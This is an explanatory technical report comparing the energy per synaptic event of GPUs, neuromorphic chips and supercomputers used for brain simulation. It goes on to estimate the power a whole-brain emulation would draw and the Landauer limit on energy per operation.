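Each synaptic event in this model needs one addition, plus its share of the neuron updates. The model does 770 million neuron updates and has 960 million synaptic events per second of biological time, or about 0.8 updates per event. If an update takes ten FLOPs, an event takes about nine in total. The random background input adds more, perhaps a few dozen, but the arithmetic would still account for well under 1% of the energy.

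Memory access probably explains part of the rest. By the earlier estimate, an H100 uses 0.9 to 6.7 nanojoules to read each scattered number, and an event involves several numbers. But simulators usually store a neuron's outgoing synapses side by side, so the program can read many of them at once, and only the additions at the end are scattered. Memory access alone is unlikely to add up to 74 nanojoules.

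The simulation also uses very little of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. At a real-time factor of 0.27, each step took 27 microseconds, enough time for the RTX 4090 to do 2.2 billion FLOPs. The neuron updates and synaptic additions need fewer than one million. GeNN, the program that produced the 74-nanojoule result, starts four GPU tasks in every step, and Senk and colleagues cite a measurement of at least 2.5 microseconds to start one on an older NVIDIA machine. If the RTX 4090 is similar, starting tasks takes over a third of each step. This delay would also limit GeNN to about ten times faster than real time on this model, however fast the GPU's arithmetic is.

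The whole workstation drew about 260 watts, less than the rated power of the GPU alone, so the GPU was not running at full capacity. It still used energy while idle. Larger networks would use more of its capacity and might lower the energy per event, as long as they fit in one GPU's memory.

For the same reason, slower and less powerful processors can use less energy per event. Rhodes and colleagues mention that a small NVIDIA processor, the Jetson TX2, used 300 nanojoules per event, compared with 470 for the V100, although the Jetson ran the benchmark 25 times slower than real time. Paolucci, Ammendola and colleagues (2015), in *Power, Energy and Speed of Embedded and Server Multi-Cores*, compared two small NVIDIA development boards with an Intel server on another cortical model. The boards took 3.3 times as long but used 2.2 microjoules per event, measured at the plug, compared with 9.8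 for the server. Subtracting idle power would have cut the boards' figure by half and the server's by three-quarters.

### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip is a processor built to run networks of spiking neurons. Most designs reduce data movement by giving each core its own small memory for its neurons and, where possible, their synapses. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short packet containing little more than the neuron's identity number, and the receiving cores do synaptic work only when a packet arrives. Published energies per event for these chips range from tens of picojoules to hundreds of nanojoules, but they were measured on such different networks that the lowest figures are of little use for estimating the energy needed to simulate cortex.

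**SpiNNaker** has the largest gap between its quoted and measured figures. For years its quoted energy was 20 nanojoules per synaptic event, but it used 601 on the cortical benchmark. The lower figure comes from a 2013 test described in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (van Albada et al., 2018). One circuit board with 48 chips ran up to 250,000 simple neurons with over a billion synaptic events per second, and drew about 30 watts. Dividing power by event rate gives about 20 nanojoules per event, or 8 after subtracting the board's idle power.

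SpiNNaker needed 12 boards to run the benchmark, which produces 0.9 billion events per second, fewer than the single board handled in the earlier measurement. Each of the 12 boards therefore processed about a twentieth as many events per second as that board. Each also drew about 46 watts instead of 30, partly because the later measurement included power supplies, fans and a network switch. The lower event rate and higher power together account for the thirtyfold difference in energy per event.

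SpiNNaker's designers had planned for time steps of 1 millisecond and about a tenth as many synapses per neuron as this model has. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a core can update only 64 neurons per step, and each such core needs three others to process incoming spikes. The synapses don't fit in the cores' own memory, so they are stored in a larger memory shared by the chip's 18 cores. When a spike arrives, a core looks up where the sender's synapses are, copies them over and unpacks them. Rhodes and colleagues measured 3.55 microseconds, or about 700 clock cycles, to process a spike with one target. Any two neurons in the model have roughly a 5% chance of being connected, so an arriving spike has on average about three targets in a group of 64 neurons. For sparsely connected populations, around half of the spikes have no targets in the group, which the core can detect only after most of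 the processing is done.

SpiNNaker also keeps to real time by discarding any spikes it hasn't processed by the end of a time step. In the benchmark it lost 3% of synaptic events with steady background input and 0.8% with random input. The firing statistics still matched the reference, but this reflects the tolerance of the test as much as the accuracy of the machine.

In 2018, *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, by Knight and Nowotny, suggested that better software might bring SpiNNaker close to 110 nanojoules per synaptic event, the figure from an earlier test with 10,000 neurons. But improved software a year later got it to 601 nanojoules. SpiNNaker 2 uses much smaller transistors, and its designers expect it to be about ten times as efficient. That would put it at around 60 nanojoules, between the RTX 4090 and the FPGA cluster.

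IBM's TrueNorth chip has a quoted energy of 26 picojoules per event, which is 130 times the brain's mid-range figure and one five-hundredth of what the IPUs use. Paolucci and colleagues point out that its synapses are single bits and that each neuron has only a few hundred of them. The benchmark has nearly 3,900 per neuron, with strengths drawn from a continuous distribution. They add that IBM's own software version of the chip used 5.7 microjoules per event on an ordinary Intel processor, even without counting idle power. TrueNorth's roughly 200,000-fold advantage over a conventional computer therefore applies to a network that suits it, and nobody has shown how much of that advantage would remain on the cortical model.

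Intel's **Loihi** also stores synapses beside its cores. Schöfmann and colleagues write that it limits the precision of synaptic strengths, the length of delays and the behaviour of neurons. Neither their list of benchmark results nor that of Senk and colleagues includes Loihi or its successor, Loihi 2, so both chips are hard to compare with the machines in the first table.

**BrainScaleS** models each neuron with an analogue circuit, in which the voltage on a capacitor follows the model's equations, instead of calculating that voltage digitally. The circuits simulate one second of biological time in 0.1 milliseconds. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the cortical model on a 20-centimetre silicon wafer and estimated that it used less than 12 nanojoules per synaptic event. They ran it for 53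 minutes, which covered more than a year of biological time.

The 12 nanojoules comes from dividing an assumed worst-case power of 2 kilowatts by 162 billion events per second, and the real power is probably much lower. To fit the model on the hardware, Schmidt and colleagues cut it from 77,000 neurons to 7,712 and from 300 million synapses to 2.4 million, or about 300 per neuron, then strengthened the remaining synapses to compensate. The test used about 6% of the wafer's 43 million synapse circuits. If all of them could work at the same rate without raising the total power, the energy would be about 0.7 nanojoules per event, but routing limits and the need to join several circuits into one neuron prevent this.

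Pfeil, Jordan and colleagues (2016) report in *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* that Spikey, an older analogue chip from the same institute with 384 neurons, uses less than 1 nanojoule per event. They also report that manufacturing differences in analogue circuits give every neuron and synapse slightly different properties, and that electrical noise generally makes two runs with identical settings produce different spikes. Brains have both problems too, so this may matter little for studying how cortex behaves in general. It matters more for copying a particular brain, where the strength of each synapse should match the map.

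The next table sets out what each design gives up in return for its energy figure.

| System | Energy per event | Network behind the figure | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpiNNaker | 601 nJ | Full benchmark | Floating-point hardware, and up to 3% of events |
| 35 FPGAs | 48 nJ | Full benchmark | Quick changes, since a new neuron model can mean redesigning the circuits |
| 4 IPUs | 13 nJ | Full benchmark | Room for larger networks |
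| BrainScaleS-1 | Under 12 nJ | 7,712 neurons, 2.4 million synapses | Over 99% of the benchmark's synapses, and exact repeatability |
| Spikey | Under 1 nJ | Chip with 384 neurons | Size and exact repeatability |
| TrueNorth | 26 pJ | A few hundred single-bit synapses per neuron | Precision and connections |

The IPUs lose the least precision and flexibility on the benchmark itself. They use 32-bit synaptic strengths, and changing the neuron model only requires recompiling the program, which takes seconds. Their main limit is memory. Schöfmann and colleagues store seven bytes per synapse, or about 2.1 gigabytes for the benchmark, and four IPUs have about 3.6 gigabytes of on-chip memory. The next standard models have at least ten times as many neurons. A newer version of BrainScaleS is much more limited in capacity, with 131,072 synapses per chip, so the benchmark would need over 2,000 chips.

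Experimental devices may use far less energy per event. Kipelkin, Kamenko and Ivošević (2026) compared published and new measurements across several types of hardware and put digital spiking processors at about 1 to 10 picojoules per event. Their lowest figure is about 2 femtojoules, for a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on its past current and can therefore store a synapse's strength. That is a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain, but it is for a single device. Their figures for whole arrays of artificial synapses reach about a nanojoule, 500,000 times higher. A simulated cortex would need a whole array, along with the wiring and circuits to carry spikes between 77,000 neurons.

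## Levels of detail and the power a simulated brain would draw

The human brain has at least 300,000 times as many synapses as the cortical benchmark, and its neurons do much more than the benchmark's two equations describe. Simulating a network of that size in real time, with the simplest neuron models, would take at least 4 megawatts on the most efficient hardware in the last section's first table that ran the full benchmark. That is about 200,000 times the 20 watts the brain uses. Simulating neurons with realistic branches and ion channels could take gigawatts.

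### What each neuron model adds

The benchmark uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a type of model that tracks a single voltage per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating each neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond of biological time. The model leaves out ion channels and the shape of the cell, and it can't reproduce bursts of spikes or a varying threshold.

The Izhikevich model reproduces many more firing patterns by adding a second variable, u, which represents the cell's recovery after a spike:

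dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts and I is the input current. When v reaches 30, the program resets it to c and adds d to u. Depending on the parameters a, b, c and d, the neuron fires regularly, in bursts or in rapid chatter. The model takes 10 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond with coarse time steps, but hundreds or thousands with steps small enough for high accuracy. Its behaviour can also change with the step size. The variables don't correspond to particular ion channels, so a researcher couldn't use the model to test the effect of a drug that blocks one.

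Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model, based on measurements of the squid's giant axon, does represent the channels:

C × dV/dt = I − gNa × m³h × (V − ENa) − gK × n⁴ × (V − EK) − gL × (V − EL)

The three subtracted terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of a channel type, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, in which the speed of opening and closing depends on the voltage through exponential functions. The model gives the actual shape of the spike, but it takes a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOPs per millisecond, because the exponentials are slow to compute and a spike is so brief that the program needs small time steps to follow it.

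These models all treat the neuron as a single point. A multi-compartment model divides it into connected segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and adds a current between neighbours proportional to their voltage difference. A branch can then produce its own local spike, and a spike at the cell body can travel back into the dendrites. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may often be enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body interact, though very detailed models use hundreds or thousands.

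Simpler models may be able to replace some of that detail. Collins (2019), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, describes a model by Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues that adds up a neuron's inputs in groups and transforms each group's total. After fitting, its activity closely matched that of a detailed multi-compartment model. Collins also describes a case where the detail was useful, in which a multi-compartment model of a fruit fly's motor neuron predicted where on the cell certain currents arise. A point neuron model can't make this prediction because it doesn't represent separate locations on the cell.

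The table's calculations cover all 86 billion human neurons but not their synapses. They use a rounded figure of 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond for each Hodgkin-Huxley compartment and the H100's 10 picojoules per 32-bit FLOP.

| Neuron model | FLOPs per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for the brain | Power for the arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4–40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 | 3–34 kW |
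| Izhikevich, coarse steps | 10–40 | 9 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 | 9–34 kW |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,000 | 9 × 10^16 | 0.9 MW |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 5,000 | 4 × 10^17 | 4.3 MW |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1,000,000 | 9 × 10^19 | 860 MW |

The levels below compartments are the cell's chemical reactions and then its atoms. Molecular dynamics programs calculate how the atoms of an ion channel move, typically over picoseconds to nanoseconds. Even powerful hardware extends this to only a few microseconds, while many of the channel processes that matter for signalling take milliseconds to seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect molecular dynamics to contribute indirectly, by supplying measurements of channels for the coarser models.

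### Estimates for whole brains

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated the computation needed to simulate a human brain at each of these levels. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its estimates run from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, and its memory requirements from 5 × 10^15 bits (about 600 terabytes) to 10^28 bits. Commonly cited figures from the roadmap are 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons and 10^22 FLOP/s for a model of the brain's electrophysiology, in which neurons have compartments and ion channels. The computation estimates span fifteen orders of magnitude mostly because it isn't known how much detail a faithful copy needs. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain".

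Their own method is to count the operations in a model's equations and multiply by the number of neurons and synapses, assuming 16-bit arithmetic. They apply it to two models. The simple one has integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose current rises and fades after each spike. The moderately complex one has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen after use. Neither model includes long-term learning, neuromodulators or non-neuronal cells. Without long-term learning, the simulated brain couldn't form new memories.

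The short web edition of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOPs) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory for a mouse brain, and about 10 exaFLOP/s (10^19 FLOP/s) and 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain.

Ten exaFLOP/s is a hundred times the top of Carlsmith's range and 10,000 times his best guess. Much of the difference probably comes from when the program updates the synapses. With 10^14 synapses and a step of 0.1 milliseconds, 10^19 FLOP/s is ten FLOPs per synapse per step, which is consistent with a program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith counts operations only when spikes arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated the requirement for this event-driven approach and found it several orders of magnitude lower.

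In the moderately complex case, neurons would need most of the computation if synapses were event-driven. At 10^14 events per second and 1 to 100 FLOPs each, the synapses need at most 10^16 FLOP/s, while the five-compartment neurons in the table above need 4 × 10^17. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to skip between spikes because their channels keep changing. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, likewise suggest that adding dendrites and learning may eventually make neurons need more computation than synapses, the reverse of today's large simulations.

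Most GPU software for neuroscience lacks good support for event-driven simulation, and in a dense network with a high firing rate, keeping track of the events can cancel much of the saving.

### Converting FLOP/s to watts

The next table multiplies each estimate by the H100's peak energy per FLOP, 0.7 picojoules at 16 bits and 10 picojoules at 32 bits.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Power at 0.7 pJ per FLOP | Power at 10 pJ per FLOP |
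| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 roadmap, lowest | 10^15 | 700 W | 10 kW |
| 2025 report, mouse | 5–10 × 10^15 | 3.5–7 kW | 50–100 kW |
| 2008 roadmap, spiking network | 10^18 | 700 kW | 10 MW |
| 2025 report, human | 10^19 | 7 MW | 100 MW |
| 2008 roadmap, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 7 GW | 100 GW |
| 2008 roadmap, highest | 10^30 | 7 × 10^17 W | 10^19 W |

The power in the last row is several times that of all the sunlight reaching the Earth, even at the lower energy per FLOP. A simulation at that level would need a different kind of computer or a way to leave out most of the chemistry.

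For the 2025 human estimate, 7 megawatts is 350,000 times the brain's power and 100 megawatts is 5 million times. The lower figure follows the report's assumption of 16-bit numbers and relies on the H100 using 0.7 picojoules per operation, which it achieves only when multiplying dense matrices. GPUs are good at updating ion channels compartment by compartment because the work is regular, but they do it mostly on their general-purpose units, so the true figure is probably closer to 100 megawatts, if the chips could stay busy.

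Hardware that can do arithmetic at this scale already exists. About 10,000 H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 10 exaFLOP/s, and xAI had assembled 100,000 of them in one cluster by the time of the 2025 report. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle where one of the report's authors works, says that emulating a human brain would take on the order of an entire data centre. It expects this to be a few decades away, and says that even with far more computing power, scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do.

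### Scaling up the measured result

The IPU result allows a check that doesn't depend on counting FLOPs. Schöfmann and colleagues simulated 300 million synapses on four chips, which together drew about 290 watts while running 22.7 times faster than real time. For 10^14 synapses, the same setup would need about 1.3 million chips drawing about 95 megawatts, not counting the power to link and cool the chips or run the servers that control them. Memory, power supplies and networks usually add a good deal to the power that the processors draw.

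The 95 megawatts is close to the 100 in the table only by coincidence. The 100 megawatts would run detailed neurons in real time at peak efficiency, whereas the 95 megawatts is based on measurements from a real machine running the simplest neurons 22.7 times faster than real time. The IPUs use 4.2 megajoules for each second of simulated brain activity, which would average 4.2 megawatts in real time.

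This average would be hard to reach in practice because idle chips still draw power. All 1.3 million chips are needed to store the synapses, but a real-time simulation would leave them idle more than 95% of the time. The RTX 4090 result, which includes the rest of the workstation, scales to about 23 megawatts in real time.

The 4.2 megawatts is 210,000 times the brain's 20 watts, while the IPUs' energy per synaptic event was 66,000 times the brain's at the middle event rate. The first ratio is larger because the benchmark's neurons fire 3.2 times a second, so a model with 10^14 synapses would have 3.2 × 10^14 events per second, more than three times the middle estimate for the brain.

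Simulating each neuron with five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments would add 4.3 megawatts at 10 picojoules per FLOP, roughly doubling the 4.2-megawatt total. Delivering spikes to simple neurons takes about as much power as this added detail. A thousand compartments per neuron would add 860 megawatts, and the neurons would then account for nearly all of the energy.

Communication between chips is the largest overhead that this scaling leaves out. The benchmark ran more slowly on eight IPUs than on four, but that test split the same network into smaller pieces, whereas a bigger brain would give each chip as much work as before. The delay in sending messages is a more serious problem. At the IPUs' speed, a 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time takes 4.4 microseconds to compute, while a message takes about 1 microsecond to cross a single link of a fast supercomputer and may have to cross several.

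A multi-GPU simulation of monkey cortex gives a rough idea of the penalty for linking GPUs. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 areas of the macaque's visual system, each as a one-millimetre-square patch, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses in total. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 V100 GPUs. It used about 3.3 times as much GPU time per synapse as the benchmark on a single V100. Only part of that factor comes from linking the GPUs, because the programs and firing patterns also differed.

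The spikes themselves contain little data. If 86 billion neurons fired once a second, and each spike went to 1,000 chips as a 40-bit message, the network would carry 3.4 × 10^15 bits per second. At 1 to 10 picojoules per bit, this would take only 3 to 34 kilowatts. In *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, a talk at a workshop on brain emulation, Andregg (2023) estimates that networking equipment costs about $10 per gigabit per second, so that capacity would cost about $34 million. Andregg also argues that estimates often overlook communication.

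But networks rarely carry such small messages efficiently. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *CerebroSim* that the average broadcast in their whole-brain simulation was only 357 bytes. Their supercomputer's links approach full speed only for packets of several kilobytes, and they calculate that messages this small would use about 4% of the capacity. Each process had to send to about 19,000 others on average.

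Spikes take longer to travel between distant brain regions, and the average delay in that model was 76 time steps. Feng and colleagues' program uses this delay to group messages together and send them early, while the processors update the neurons. As the network grew in proportion to the machine, from 144 nodes (individual computers within the machine) to 18,432, the main part of the simulation kept 91% of its efficiency.

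### Why memory sets the number of chips

A simulated synapse takes up memory all the time but needs processing only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for 11 billion synapses at the seven bytes per synapse that Schöfmann and colleagues use. At one spike per second, those synapses would produce 11 billion events per second. By the earlier estimate, the memory can supply about 105 billion numbers per second from scattered locations, so the chip would fill its memory well before it reached that speed limit.

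Storing 10^14 synapses would take about 8,750 H100s, which would draw 6 megawatts at full power. The arithmetic would need only about 150 of them, even at 100 FLOPs per event and 32-bit precision, so the other 98% would be needed only for their memory.

Real programs also need memory for lookup tables, incoming spikes and neurons. The table shows how many synapses each system held per chip or node in a published run, and how many such units would be needed to hold 10^14 synapses.

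| System | Memory per unit | Synapses per unit | Units for 10^14 synapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphcore IPU | 0.9 GB, on the chip | 75 million | 1.3 million |
| A100 GPU, Golosio and colleagues | 64 GB, beside the chip | 2.5 billion | 40,000 |
| LineShine node, Feng and colleagues | 576 GB, mostly ordinary memory | 22 billion | 4,600 |

The systems with fewer units have larger but slower memory. The IPU's memory is on the processor, so each access uses little energy, but there is only room for a small amount of memory. A LineShine node has 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so it holds almost 300 times as many synapses, but fetching most of them uses more energy and takes longer. Designers can reduce the number of chips or the energy per event, but doing both is hard with current memory.

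Modeling synapses in more detail quickly uses up this space. Each extra 32-bit number per synapse, such as a record of recent use or a slowly changing component of its strength, adds 400 terabytes for 10^14 synapses, which is the memory of 5,000 more H100s. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, all these figures are ten times higher.

Feng and colleagues save memory by regenerating each neuron's connections from a random seed whenever it fires, instead of storing them. In a test on part of the model, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method can't be used for a copy of an actual brain, or for any model whose synapses change as it learns.

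Updating every synapse at every time step, which the 10-exaFLOP/s estimate seems to assume, would make memory speed the limit instead. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes once. If synapses filled that memory and the program had to read them all every 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, the simulation would run about 240 times slower than real time, however fast the arithmetic was. Simulating a brain in real time would mean reading a petabyte 10,000 times a second. At 3.44 picojoules per bit, this would take about 275 megawatts, nearly 40 times the 7 megawatts for the arithmetic at 16 bits.

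Supercomputer memory has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare NEC's Earth Simulator of 2004, which had 41 teraFLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory, with today's El Capitan, which has 1.74 exaFLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes. Arithmetic speed rose about 42,000-fold and memory only 540-fold. El Capitan could still hold the 1 to 3 petabytes of the 2025 estimate.

### The largest simulations so far

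Several groups have now run models with about as many neurons as a human brain. All of them used integrate-and-fire neurons, and none had a map of actual synapses.

| Model | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-scale cerebellum (2021) | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 times slower than life |
| Fudan University's whole brain (2024) | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65–119 times slower than life |
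| CerebroSim whole brain (2026) | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | – |
| Mouse cortex with detailed neurons (2025) | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | – |

The cerebellum that Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues simulated on the K computer had most of the brain's neurons but relatively few of its synapses, because the cerebellum's granule cells have few inputs. The model reproduced a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. Its Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's output neurons, fired at rates that varied between 50 and 80 spikes per second, within the range measured in animals.

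To build the Fudan model, Wenlian Lu and colleagues used brain scans to estimate the density of neurons in each three-millimetre cube of tissue and the chance of connections between cubes. They then adjusted the model to match scans of a person looking at pictures, and its simulated activity reached a correlation of 0.75 with those scans across the cortex. A scan measures blood flow averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the match is weak evidence that individual neurons fire as they should.

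Each of the Fudan GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory, or under five bytes per synapse. Golosio and colleagues note that the program doesn't store information on individual synapses. If each GPU drew 300 watts, a typical rating for that kind of chip, the machine used about 4.2 megawatts. Running 65 times slower than real time, it used 270 megajoules per second of simulated brain activity, 14 million times what the brain uses. Assuming that this fastest run was the one at the lowest firing rate, 7 spikes per second, each synaptic event took about 0.8 microjoules. The V100 used 0.47 microjoules per event on the cortical benchmark, so the gap measured on one square millimetre of cortex seems to hold at the size of a brain.

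Wang and Aimone point out that the Fudan run modelled about a tenth of the brain's synapses, which they count as 10^15, using about a tenth of the computing speed of an exascale machine (10^18 FLOP/s). They conclude that today's largest computers are in the right range for modelling every synapse. This is true of the model's size, but a machine ten times larger than Fudan's would still run the full model dozens of times slower than real time. At the Fudan speeds, simulating one day of brain activity takes two to four months. Wang and Aimone say researchers need much faster runs because many brain disorders develop over weeks or months.

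Feng and colleagues' CerebroSim has twice as many synapses as the Fudan model and also takes its wiring statistics from brain scans. It ran on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that ranks first in TOP500 (2026), the list of the world's fastest supercomputers, at 2.2 exaFLOP/s. The simulation sustained 24 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used. LineShine reaches a similar 22 petaFLOP/s on HPCG, a standard test that depends on fetching scattered data. The simulation's low speed is therefore due more to a general weakness of such machines than to a fault in the program.

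TOP500 gives LineShine's power as about 42 megawatts, so the 18,432 nodes in the brain simulation would have drawn 34 megawatts if they used as much power as they did on the ranking's benchmark. At that power, the simulation would have used 1.4 nanojoules per FLOP, more than 70 times the machine's 19 picojoules on the benchmark. The actual power may have been lower, since processors use less power when they are waiting for memory. Feng and colleagues report that the main computation took about 2,900 seconds but don't say how much biological time it covered, so the energy per synaptic event is unknown.

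Golosio and colleagues project that their GPU program will reach 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses on JUPITER, a European exascale supercomputer. Their largest runs used 1,024 GPUs to simulate about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, about a fortieth of the target number of synapses. For bigger networks, they had four GPUs build their share of the model as though the rest existed, which tests memory use and construction time but not simulation speed.

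The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, is far smaller but has the most detailed neurons. Feng and colleagues' summary of the work gives an estimated 7.3 petaFLOP/s for 9 million neurons, or about 800 million FLOPs per neuron for each second of computing. At 1,000 FLOPs per compartment per millisecond, that would be enough to run about 800 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron in real time. Fugaku draws roughly 30 megawatts at full load, so the simulation used up to 3 watts per neuron, compared with a fifth of a nanowatt in a human brain. Extending it to the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex at the same speed on the same hardware would take about 1,800 Fugakus and 50 gigawatts.

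## Physical limits on energy per operation

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A synaptic event uses tens of millions of times as much energy on the middle estimate, and so does a low-precision FLOP on the newest GPUs. These ratios don't show how much either could improve, because the limit applies to erasing bits and not to arithmetic.

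### Deriving the limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer published the argument in 1961. It relies on entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has two states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one state, so its entropy falls by k ln 2.

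The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy can't fall, so the cell's surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. For a chip running at 80°C, it is 3.4 × 10^-21 joules. Body temperature is the right one to use for the brain even in a cold room, because the brain has to shed its heat through the blood and skull, as the physicist Jess Riedel pointed out to Carlsmith.

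The minimum is lower for a predictable bit. A cell that holds 0 nine times out of ten carries 0.47 bits of information, so erasing it can take as little as 0.47 × kT ln 2. *Extending Landauer's Bound from Bit Erasure to Arbitrary Computation* (2015) describes how a device must be tuned to the probability of each input to reach this minimum, and how a mismatch takes extra work. Some physicists and philosophers have disputed the derivation of Landauer's principle, but Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy describes it as widely accepted.

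### Arithmetic without erasure

A computer that adds two 8-bit numbers, stores the 8-bit result and discards both inputs erases at least 8 bits. If it keeps one input, it can recover the other by subtraction, so it has erased nothing and Landauer's limit doesn't apply. Carlsmith gives the example of splitting a number into its two prime factors. This can take a lot of arithmetic, but multiplying the factors gives back the original number, so in theory it requires no erasure.

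Reversible computing applies this idea to whole programs. The computer runs a calculation, copies the answer, then runs the calculation backwards to clear its intermediate results without erasing them. *Reversible Computation isn't Free* (Gidney, 2017) explains that such a program only toggles bits and is in principle just as powerful as an ordinary one. It needs more time and circuitry, by something like a small multiple.

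The hardware is much harder to build. To benefit from reversible computing, a machine must also lose almost no energy to friction, resistance or leakage. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, told Carlsmith that the biggest obstacle is the trade-off between energy loss and speed, and that the engineering required is far beyond that of today's best devices.

### Reliability and speed

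A bit needs an energy barrier between its two states to stop random thermal motion from flipping it. The probability that thermal motion carries a bit over a barrier of energy E is roughly

probability of error = e^(−E/kT)

A barrier of kT ln 2 fails half the time, which is too often for a useful switch. At room temperature, a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (1 electronvolt, or eV, is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules) fails about 2% of the time, and a barrier of 1 eV fails about once in 6 × 10^16 tries. If 1% of an H100's 80 billion transistors switched a billion times a second, there would still be about 13 errors per second with 1 eV barriers. Raising the barriers to 1.4 eV would reduce that to about one error every five days.

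Conventional chips lose the whole barrier energy as heat whenever a bit changes. In a passage quoted under the forum post *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, Frank puts the minimum for a reliable chip of this kind at about 1 eV per bit operation, more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

A slower procedure can use less energy. It lowers the barrier, gradually raises the energy of the unwanted state so that the bit drifts out of it, then restores the barrier. In the post's model, erasure can become almost certain while the energy used approaches kT ln 2. In a comment, Frank agreed that more complicated procedures can get closer to the minimum, but said that they generally take longer and that most analyses ignore the energy used by the control mechanism.

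### Erasures per synaptic event and per FLOP

The table divides energies from earlier sections by the Landauer limit at body temperature. The GPU figures are peak ratings.

| Operation | Energy | Bit erasures at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting one ATP molecule | 0.086 attojoules (10^-18 J) | 29 |
| One additional synaptic event, Lennie's budget | 12 femtojoules | 4 million |
| One 4-bit FLOP, Rubin | 66 femtojoules | 22 million |
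| One synaptic event, all of the brain's power, middle rate | 200 femtojoules | 67 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP, H100 | 0.71 picojoules | 240 million |
| One 32-bit FLOP, H100 | 10 picojoules | 3.4 billion |
| One synaptic event simulated on four IPUs | 13 nanojoules | 4.4 trillion |

With the brain's lowest and highest event rates, the figure for a synaptic event runs from 670 million down to 7 million.

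The physical minimum energy for an operation depends on how many bits it has to erase. An ordinary FLOP on n-bit numbers erases at least n bits. Current digital multipliers erase many more, about 8n² according to a 2011 estimate that Carlsmith cites, or 2,048 for a 16-bit multiplication. At 2,048 bits per operation, the H100 uses about 120,000 times the Landauer limit for each bit erased.

The number of bits a synaptic event erases is unknown. If the event does the work of one 8-bit multiplication, which would erase 512 bits in a digital multiplier, the brain uses about 130,000 times the Landauer limit, almost the same multiple as the H100. If the event erases only one bit, the brain uses 67 million times the limit. The brain's distance from the limit therefore depends on how much computation a synaptic event does, which is also why the number of FLOPs per synaptic event is uncertain.

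### Capping the brain's FLOP/s

In Carlsmith's limit method, the brain's 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. The maximum FLOP/s then depends on how many bits each FLOP erases.

| Assumption | Erasures per 8-bit FLOP | Most FLOP/s on 20 watts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One bit per FLOP | 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
| One erasure per bit of the result | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| Current multiplier designs | 512 | 10^19 |
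| One erasure per transistor, 3,000 transistors | 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 |

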